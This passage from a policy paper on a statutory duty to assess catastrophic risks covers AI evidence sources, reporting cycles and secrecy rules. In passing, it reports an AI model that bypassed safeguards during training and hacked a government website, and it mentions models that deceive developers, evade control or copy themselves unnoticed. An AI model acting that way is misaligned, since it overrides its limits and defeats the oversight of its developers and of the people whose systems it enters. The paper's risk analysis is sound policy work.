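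If Parliament created either regulator, a commissioner would not need any power over AI companies. The commissioner would still have work to do, because the Joint Committee concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, which mainly concern people alive today. A regulator with thousands of complaints about unfair recruitment software could easily neglect a catastrophe that has never happened. The commissioner could ask how many of the regulator's staff worked on the risk of losing control of AI, and publish the answer.

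An AI regulator would also have no reason to study a pathogen engineered without AI, or to ask whether Welsh hospitals could cope with one. Those questions would remain for the expert committee and the commissioner.

### Evidence from developers and foreign regulators

Several sources of evidence already exist, but they have different readers.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use only inside the company. These internal-use summaries matter because a model can do damage before its release. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or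 serious injury. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of them with the companies' names removed.

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice also send the AI Office a detailed report on each model. The public may see only a summary, and a British commissioner has no right to see more.

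Illinois requires audits of AI developers, which could show whether they follow their own safety procedures. A developer with weak procedures can still pass, so the commissioner would need to know what standard the auditor applied. But Illinois law gives a British official no right to see the auditor's working papers.

Developers also publish their own safety reports, often called system cards. These can run to hundreds of pages and contain results that nobody outside the company could have produced. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Two companies could therefore report similar results and reach opposite conclusions.

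For a broader view, the commissioner could use the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second edition, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, summarises research on what AI systems can do, their risks and possible safeguards. It includes no new tests of models and does not examine any one country's preparations.

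The table shows who receives each type of evidence.

| Evidence | Who receives it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 reports on new models | Anyone | Yes, though the developer may remove sensitive details |
| SB 53 summaries of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| SB 53 incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | Only an anonymous annual summary |
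| EU model and incident reports | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities for some incidents | Mostly not |
| Illinois audits | The developer first | A British commissioner has no right to the full audit |
| Developers' own safety reports | Anyone | Yes, but the developer chooses the contents |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and the public | Yes |
| AISI evaluations | The developer and the UK government | Some results |

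A commissioner who could read only the public documents would have plenty of evidence about what models can do, but much less about what has gone wrong. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. SB 53 mostly counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A hack that hurt nobody might therefore go unreported under that law, although it could greatly help an assessor judge the chance of something worse.

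### What one AISI evaluation can show

In April 2026 AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The testers had the model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, from exploring the network to taking complete control. They estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

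The simulated network had known weaknesses and no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

A commissioner could reasonably conclude that an attacker with this model could take over some weakly defended networks with little human skill. The next step would be to find out how many such networks the country has. Suppose a survey of Welsh hospitals and councils found 20 with similar weaknesses, and an attacker had already got into all of them.

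- At the success rate in the test, 30%, one attempt on each would give the attacker control of about six.
- Ten attempts are a small sample. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the attacker might take over one network or 13.
- If staff at half of the 20 would notice the attack and stop it, the expected number falls from six to three.

Even without knowing which figure is right, the commissioner can recommend that the 20 bodies fix the weaknesses, monitor their networks and keep paper copies of essential records. Welsh public bodies could carry out the survey without Anthropic's help, and it would probably be more useful than another test of the model.

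The evaluation is much weaker evidence of how probable a global catastrophe is. For one to happen, someone who wanted to cause enormous harm would first have to get the model. Second, their attack would have to succeed in many countries at once, against actively defended networks. Third, the damage would have to last long enough to kill a tenth of humanity, perhaps by stopping food and water supplies. AISI measured only part of the second step. If experts' estimates for the first and third steps each vary by a factor of 100, the estimated probability of a catastrophe can vary by a factor of 10,000, however accurately AISI measures the model's skill.

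AISI had also told the model to attack, so the results do not show whether it would do so unprompted. Newer models have appeared since, so a commissioner quoting the April figures today would probably understate what the best systems can do.

### Testing, commissioning or checking

The commissioner could test AI models, commission an assessment of the risk, or check that someone else's assessment is adequate. The table lists the powers and resources each option would need. The costs of commissioning and checking assessments are rough guesses and would depend on how much the law required.

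| Role | Legal powers | People and money |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | A right to examine models before release, without their safeguards; a right to the developer's own test results; penalties for refusal | 100 or more specialists, secure computers and tens of millions of pounds a year |
| Commissioning assessments | Power to fund research and publish it; legal permission for AISI and regulators to share evidence | Four or five staff able to judge scientific work, and £1 million to £3 million for each assessment |
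| Checking assessments | A right to see the whole assessment and the evidence behind it; a right to a written reply by a deadline | Three to five staff, at least one with experience of testing models; about £500,000 a year |

A commissioner who tested models would duplicate AISI and compete with it for staff. Penalties would work only against companies that wanted to do business in Britain. A developer that trained a model in California and used it only there could refuse a British request with few consequences.

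Commissioning researchers is more practical, especially in a country without a body like AISI. They would need access to company or government evidence as well as permission to publish. Without that access, a British university would face the same shortage of evidence on AI as RAND's team did. The law should therefore allow AISI to share confidential results with researchers who have security clearance. The commissioner would also need to ask the researchers about any ties to AI companies.

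The commissioner's office is best suited to checking assessments, provided it can see more than the published version. If an assessment put the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic at 1 in 10,000 a year, staff could ask which models AISI had tested, whether it had removed their safeguards, which companies had refused access, and how the assessors got from the test results to that probability. Staff with security clearance could read any secret parts of the answer, and the commissioner could say publicly whether that material supported the conclusion without revealing the details.

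A Welsh commissioner would probably need the UK Parliament to grant a right to see AISI's evidence. An agreement with AISI would be quicker, but a later minister could cancel it.

Neither checking nor commissioning can produce evidence that nobody has collected. If a company refused to let AISI test a model, the commissioner could announce that the assessment contained no independent evidence about it, which might embarrass the company into allowing the test. If the company still refused, only a regulator with the powers the two parliamentary committees want could require it to comply.

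## How should the duty be reported on?

The assessor should publish a full report at least every two years, and a short interim report after certain events, such as a serious loss of control over an AI system. For each risk, the report should give a probability range, name the minister responsible and set a date for the minister's reply. A drafter could borrow from the national risk reports that New Zealand and the UK publish, but officials did not design them for risks as extreme or fast-changing as those from AI.

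### New Zealand's long-term insights briefings

New Zealand's Public Service Act 2020 required the head of each government department to publish a "long-term insights briefing" every three years, written independently of ministers. The Public Service Commission's *He Puka Whakamārama i te Pae Tawhiti Long-term Insights Briefings* describes the briefing as "a think piece" and not government policy. Officials could set out the strengths and weaknesses of different policies but could not choose between them, according to RNZ's *MPs hear submissions on Public Service Bill* (2025). Ministers therefore had no recommendation to accept or reject.

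RNZ counted 34 departments with this duty, but since June 2026 there has been only one briefing. The New Zealand Parliament's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* requires the head of the prime minister's department to consult the public on a draft and produce the briefing at least once every three years, still independently of ministers.

David Wilson, the Clerk of the House, who advises MPs on procedure, objected to the change. Almost every select committee had received a briefing on its own subject and could question officials about it. He accepted that the briefings needed better coordination, but suggested that the prime minister's department could coordinate them while other departments kept writing them. Of the 94 submitters, 68 opposed the bill, according to a committee report (New Zealand Parliament, 2025), but this is weak evidence about the briefings because most submissions focused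 on the bill's changes to diversity rules.

A single briefing could suit catastrophic risks, which affect many departments at once. But the 2026 Act does not say what the briefing must cover. If the first briefing were about ageing and the second about housing, the government might not have examined AI by the middle of 2032.

### The 2025 hazards briefing and risk register

The Ministry for the Environment wrote *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025), one of the last briefings under the old rules, jointly with the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The briefing describes six major hazards and gives probabilities for several, but over different periods, which makes them hard to compare. The table converts some of these to ten-year probabilities, assuming that each hazard's probability is the same every year.

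| Event | Likelihood in the briefing | Chance within ten years | Possible deaths in New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less severe pandemic | About once in 25 years | 34% | 15,000 to 27,000 |
| Highly infectious and virulent pandemic | About once in 200 years | 5% | 375,000 to 450,000 |
| Rupture of the Alpine Fault | 75% in 50 years | 24% | No figure |
| Very large tsunami | Once in 500 years | 2% | 33,000 |
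| Volcanic eruption on the scale of Tambora in 1815, anywhere in the world | Once or twice in 1,000 years | 1% to 2% | No figure |

The pandemic figures are for an outbreak with no measures to limit its spread. On average, the worse pandemic would cause about 2,000 deaths a year, about 30 times as many as the tsunami's 66. Boyd and Wilson argued in 2021 that a register should rank risks by their average yearly harm, and with figures like these, officials could already do so for some hazards.

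The briefing gives no such figures for AI. It covers only hazards, which it defines as non-malicious, and the government classes disruption from AI and biotechnology as a security threat. The main text discusses New Zealand's reliance on AI and how AI could help the country build resilience. AI as a security threat is covered mainly in an annex, the 2025 National Risk Register, which lists 14 hazards and 11 threats in alphabetical order with a short description of each.

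The relevant entry covers the "adoption or misuse" of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Its examples for AI are automated cyberattacks and disinformation, and it does not mention AI that escapes human control. On the register's web page, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet names itself as the coordinating agency for this risk but leaves the space for further information blank.

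Readers also cannot follow changes in the register. An older page from New Zealand's Cabinet Office gives the number of national risks as 42. The current page gives 28, but its table has only 25 rows, probably because one row combines failures of water, telecommunications, transport and energy. Without a list of changes, nobody outside government can tell whether officials merged or dropped the missing risks.

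Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025), in *New government document on hazards*, identified four major omissions from the draft briefing: AI catastrophes, nuclear war, volcanic winters and the most extreme pandemics. They noted that some groups of experts consider an AI catastrophe more likely than other major catastrophes. The final version added eruptions like Tambora, which can cool the climate and cause famines far away, but still left out AI catastrophes and nuclear war.

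In April 2026 Boyd and Wilson judged the final briefing "substantially better" than the draft. They welcomed the new annex and the attention to basic needs and to public involvement in decisions. But they thought the register was still little more than a list of bad things, and wanted a second register of possible precautions that the public could debate.

### The UK register and chronic risks

Unlike New Zealand's register, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (July 2026) includes estimates of likelihood and impact. The most severe risks are a pandemic and the loss of drinking water, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from BCI, a professional body for business continuity. The government considers both highly likely and potentially catastrophic.

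Recent editions estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years, and of deliberate attacks over two. The five-year period is an improvement on the two-year limit that Lord Bird criticised in 2021, but it is still much shorter than the 25 years in clause 16 of his bill. The UK Health Security Agency also looks five years ahead in its more detailed assessment of health threats.

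The register's scales are a bigger problem for extreme risks. In the 2023 edition, the lowest of five likelihood bands included everything below 0.2%, and the top band for deaths began at just over 1,000. Judged on deaths alone, a 1 in 600 chance of killing 2,000 people would fall in the same square of the grid as a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone. The scales work for planning ambulances and flood defences, but an assessor of existential risk would need more bands for very low likelihoods and very high death tolls.

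The government scores sudden emergencies in its main register but not "chronic" risks, and it has mostly dealt with AI separately, as a chronic risk. It defines chronic risks, in a passage quoted by Boyd and Wilson, as continuous challenges that "gradually erode" the economy, community, way of life or national security. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science published an analysis of these risks in 2025.

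In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that officials kept all risks under review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Chronic" reasonably describes a slow loss of trust caused by AI-generated disinformation, but an AI system that escaped control or helped someone release a pathogen could cause an emergency within days. A report under the new duty should therefore cover AI as both a chronic risk and a possible cause of sudden emergencies, with a separate estimate for each sudden scenario.

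### The fiscal risks report and the Treasury's reply

The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's economic forecaster, published its first *Fiscal risks report* in July 2017. It examined events that could damage the public finances, such as a recession or a banking crisis. The government's fiscal charter requires the Treasury to respond formally, which it did a year later in *Managing fiscal risks*. In its 2019 report, the office returned to the risks it had listed in 2017 and took account of the Treasury's answers.

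This sequence of report, reply and follow-up is the best British model for the new duty. Neither the National Risk Register nor the New Zealand briefings require a minister to respond to specific findings. The office can also assess very large risks. In 2021 it examined three that it considered potentially catastrophic for the public finances: the pandemic, climate change and the cost of government debt.

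The model needs two changes. The office measures harm to the public finances, which is a poor guide to the severity of the worst catastrophes because there would be no public finances after extinction. A year is also too long to wait for an answer about a technology that may have changed completely by then.

### How often to report

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time for this measure at roughly four months. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months for a stricter version requiring 80% success. METR's own estimate for 2019 to 2025 was longer, at about seven months.

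The table shows how much the measure would grow between reports at each rate.

| Time between reports | Example | Doublings at four months each | Growth at four months | Growth at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Australia's long-term insights briefings | 3 | 8 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | The model clause | 6 | 64 times | 11 times |
| 3 years | New Zealand's briefing | 9 | 512 times | 35 times |
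| 5 years | UK climate risk assessment | 15 | About 33,000 times | 380 times |
| 10 years | US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | 30 | About 1 billion times | About 145,000 times |

If a model could complete a 16-hour task today, after 15 doublings it could complete one of about 524,000 hours, or some 260 years of full-time work for one person. This is arithmetic, not a forecast. METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and progress could slow long before then. The likelihood of a catastrophe also does not rise in proportion to task length. But even at the slower rate, an assessor who reported every five years would describe models far weaker than those in use by the time the next report was due.

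Annual reports would be more up to date, but a small office might spend most of its time writing them. Australia keeps the work manageable by requiring at least one briefing each financial year, which the government tables in both houses of parliament (APSC, *Long-term Insights Briefings*). Each briefing covers specific policy challenges, so a particular risk may not come up again for years.

Publishing the full report every two years is a sensible compromise. The assessor doesn't need to repeat all the research each time, because some risks, such as an asteroid impact, will hardly change in that time. Most of the effort could go into AI and biotechnology.

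### Interim reports

The UK government now reassesses its national risks more regularly, in a process its *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) calls "dynamic". *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also from the government, promises updates to the public register "at appropriate intervals". This flexibility lets officials respond quickly, but it also lets them delay an embarrassing update without missing a deadline.

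The 90-day rule in the model clause leaves a similar choice to the assessor. The law could add a list of events that always require an interim report within 90 days:

- Official testers find that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon or another means of mass killing.
- An AI system evades its developer's control and gains access to somebody else's computers.
- A laboratory accident or deliberate attack releases a pathogen that someone has modified to spread more easily.
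- A government or company cuts off the access that the assessor relied on for an earlier finding.

An OpenAI model's hacking of an Australian health statistics website, which became public in September 2026, would meet the second condition. If the last full report had come out in June 2026, Parliament would wait until June 2028 on a two-year cycle for an official view of what the incident meant. With the list, it would have one by the end of December 2026.

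Too many triggers would overload the office with minor incidents. The assessor should therefore be able to publish one page explaining why an event does not change the estimates. The commissioner could ask for more if that explanation were poor. An interim report should never postpone the next full one, because a minister could then avoid a thorough review by encouraging a series of short updates.

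Interim reports cannot replace the fixed cycle, because a risk can grow through many small changes, none of which meets a condition on the list. Officials can also always argue about whether an event qualifies, while a fixed date leaves them much less to argue about.

### How to report uncertain probabilities

The assessor should give the probability of each risk as a number, use the same time period for all of them, and explain where the numbers come from. Words such as "unlikely" are too imprecise for this subject. British intelligence analysts use a scale that attaches percentages to such words, but its lowest category, "remote chance", covers everything up to about 5%, which would include almost every existential risk.

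A single number can also mislead. Suppose five experts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years as 1 in 100, 1 in 500, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

- The middle estimate is 1 in 1,000.
- The ordinary average is about 1 in 380, because the most worried expert has a large effect on it.
- Without that expert, the average falls to about 1 in 1,300.

Each of these figures is a fair summary, and a minister could choose whichever suited the budget. The report should publish all five estimates, which range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and explain what the experts disagree about. If they disagree mainly about whether a model could copy itself without being noticed, testers can study that question before the next report.

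Any panel member who disagrees with the range should be able to publish an alternative figure separately, with reasons, in a few hundred words. Otherwise, a panel under pressure to agree may settle on a vague sentence that everyone can accept, and readers will think the experts agree more than they do.

The report should also show each estimate beside the previous one, with the reason for any change. A rise from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,000 could mean that AI models have become more dangerous, but it could also happen without any increase in danger, because scientists have better evidence or the assessor has started counting a type of accident it used to ignore.

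The probability also depends on what people do about the risk, as Boyd and Wilson mention in their 2021 article. The assessor should state whether an estimate assumes today's precautions. Where possible, the assessor should also give a second range for the risk if the government followed the report's advice.

### What to withhold, and who checks it

A report can leave out details that would help people cause harm, such as changes that would make a virus spread more easily, unfixed security weaknesses and the identity of intelligence sources. It can still say that the risk exists, how large it may be, who is responsible and whether the government has a plan. Boyd and Wilson accept that a register may omit highly sensitive material, but argue for publishing as much as possible because a government that has announced a risk must deal with it or openly accept it.

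IEMA's *National Risk Register highlights climate and biodiversity crisis as key threats* (2023) says that the 2023 edition of the UK Government's *National Risk Register* was the first to follow the structure of the classified assessment behind it. That edition left information out only for a specific reason, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. A general statement like this does not tell readers which entries are incomplete. Commercial confidentiality is also a weaker reason than national security. It may justify hiding how a model works, but not the fact that its developer refused a safety test.

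When risk reports are secret by default, readers may have to trust officials' reasons for withholding material, as happened in New Zealand. Officials there drafted a national risk report in 2018, but the public saw it only after someone formally requested it. In a reply dated December 2022, published in *Official Information Act request* (2023), the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet withheld parts of the draft and stated that it had found no public interest strong enough to justify releasing them.

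The country's 2026 Act contains a better method, although for a different purpose. The Public Service Commissioner can, on security grounds, stop government agencies from using a particular supplier. If the decision relies on classified information, the notice to the supplier must say so, and the supplier can request a summary. The commissioner and the agency that holds the information must agree on its contents. They can refuse the request only if any adequate summary would reveal secrets.

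A report on catastrophic risk could use the same idea together with a confidential annex:

1. The assessor writes a complete version and marks each passage that it wants to withhold.
2. The public version shows where each gap is, with the reason and a one-sentence summary of what is missing.
3. A parliamentary committee whose members may read classified material receives both versions.
4. The committee asks of each gap whether a capable attacker would learn anything useful from the missing text. If not, it recommends publication.
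5. Within two months, the committee states publicly whether the annex supports the report's conclusions.
6. The assessor reconsiders every gap in the next full report, since a weakness that somebody has repaired may no longer need to be secret.

The UK already has a suitable body in the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses and can read secret documents. The committee must say when it has left material out of a report for security reasons. But the prime minister has to clear its reports before publication and can delay them. The committee sent him its report on Russia in October 2019, and the report did not appear until July 2020. A law on catastrophic risk should let the committee publish its opinion on the annex after a fixed period, with only the secret details removed.

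### A model report

The full report could have seven parts:

1. What has changed since the last report
2. A table of every risk, ranked by average yearly harm where the evidence allows, with the others listed separately
3. An entry for each risk, in the same format
4. Precautions that would help with several risks, and what they would cost
5. Earlier recommendations and what happened to them
6. Methods, disagreements and missing evidence
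7. A list of what the assessor withheld, with the commissioner's opinion on the report

The table below is an example entry for part 3. Every fact and figure in it is invented, including the publication date of 1 March 2028.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Someone uses an AI model to help make a pathogen that kills at least 10% of humanity |
| Evidence | AISI tested ten models without their safeguards. Three helped trained scientists correct failed experiments. No test has shown that an untrained person could complete every step. Two developers refused access. |
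| Range | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year with today's precautions, or about 0.03% to 3% over 30 years |
| Main reason for the range | Experts disagree about how hard it is to produce a pathogen after designing it |
| Dissent | One of seven panel members puts the risk below 1 in a million a year, because she thinks laboratory skill will remain the main obstacle |
| Change since last report | The upper figure was 1 in 3,000. The increase comes from new test results and not from a new method. |
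| Who is responsible | The technology secretary |
| Action taken | The government asked companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders, and most agreed |
| Gap | The checks are voluntary, and four suppliers do not carry them out |
| Recommendation | Require all suppliers to carry out the checks by 1 January 2029, with fines for those that do not |
| Withheld | Which laboratory steps the models helped with; the full text is in the confidential annex |
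| Deadline for reply | 1 June 2028 |

The probability range is very wide, but the recommendation does not depend on the exact figure. Checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences is fairly cheap and would also help against attackers who do not use AI. The entry names a single minister because two departments that share a task can each wait for the other to act.

The model clause does not yet require the government to reply, so it needs another paragraph: "The responsible minister must publish a reply to each recommendation within three months, stating what the government will do and by when, or why it rejects the recommendation." If the minister missed the deadline, the commissioner could report this to Parliament and, if the law allowed, go to court.

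### Whether anyone acted on the report

In 2026 a conflict in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and threatened New Zealand's fuel supply. In Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, Matt Boyd says he and his colleagues published a warning about this weakness in 2023, and the foreign ministry modelled the same scenario in July 2025. He concludes that the country did not lack foresight. Boyd has a stake in the argument because he wrote some of the earlier work, but the example shows that a correct warning does not ensure good preparation.

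Counting accepted recommendations would exaggerate a report's influence, because a department can accept advice to do something it had already planned. The auditor should therefore collect each department's plans and budgets shortly before publication and compare them with what the department does over the next two years. Suppose ministers accept 15 of a report's 20 recommendations, and departments complete eight of those on time. If five of the eight were already planned, the report can have changed at most three decisions.

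The auditor could then look more closely at those three. Dated documents may show that officials changed a budget after reading the report, or that they were responding to a disaster overseas. Interviews would help, though officials may credit the report out of politeness. The revised New Zealand briefing shows how hard it can be to tell what caused a change. Boyd and Wilson asked for a public risk register and more on global risks, and the final version contained some of both, but its writers may have planned those changes anyway.

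Spending cuts prompted by an assessment should count as results, just as new spending does. If an assessment found that a risk was a tenth as large as ministers had thought, and they moved the money to hospitals, the report would have served its purpose. After five years, the independent reviewer in the model clause could use the record of these changes to judge whether the duty was worth keeping.
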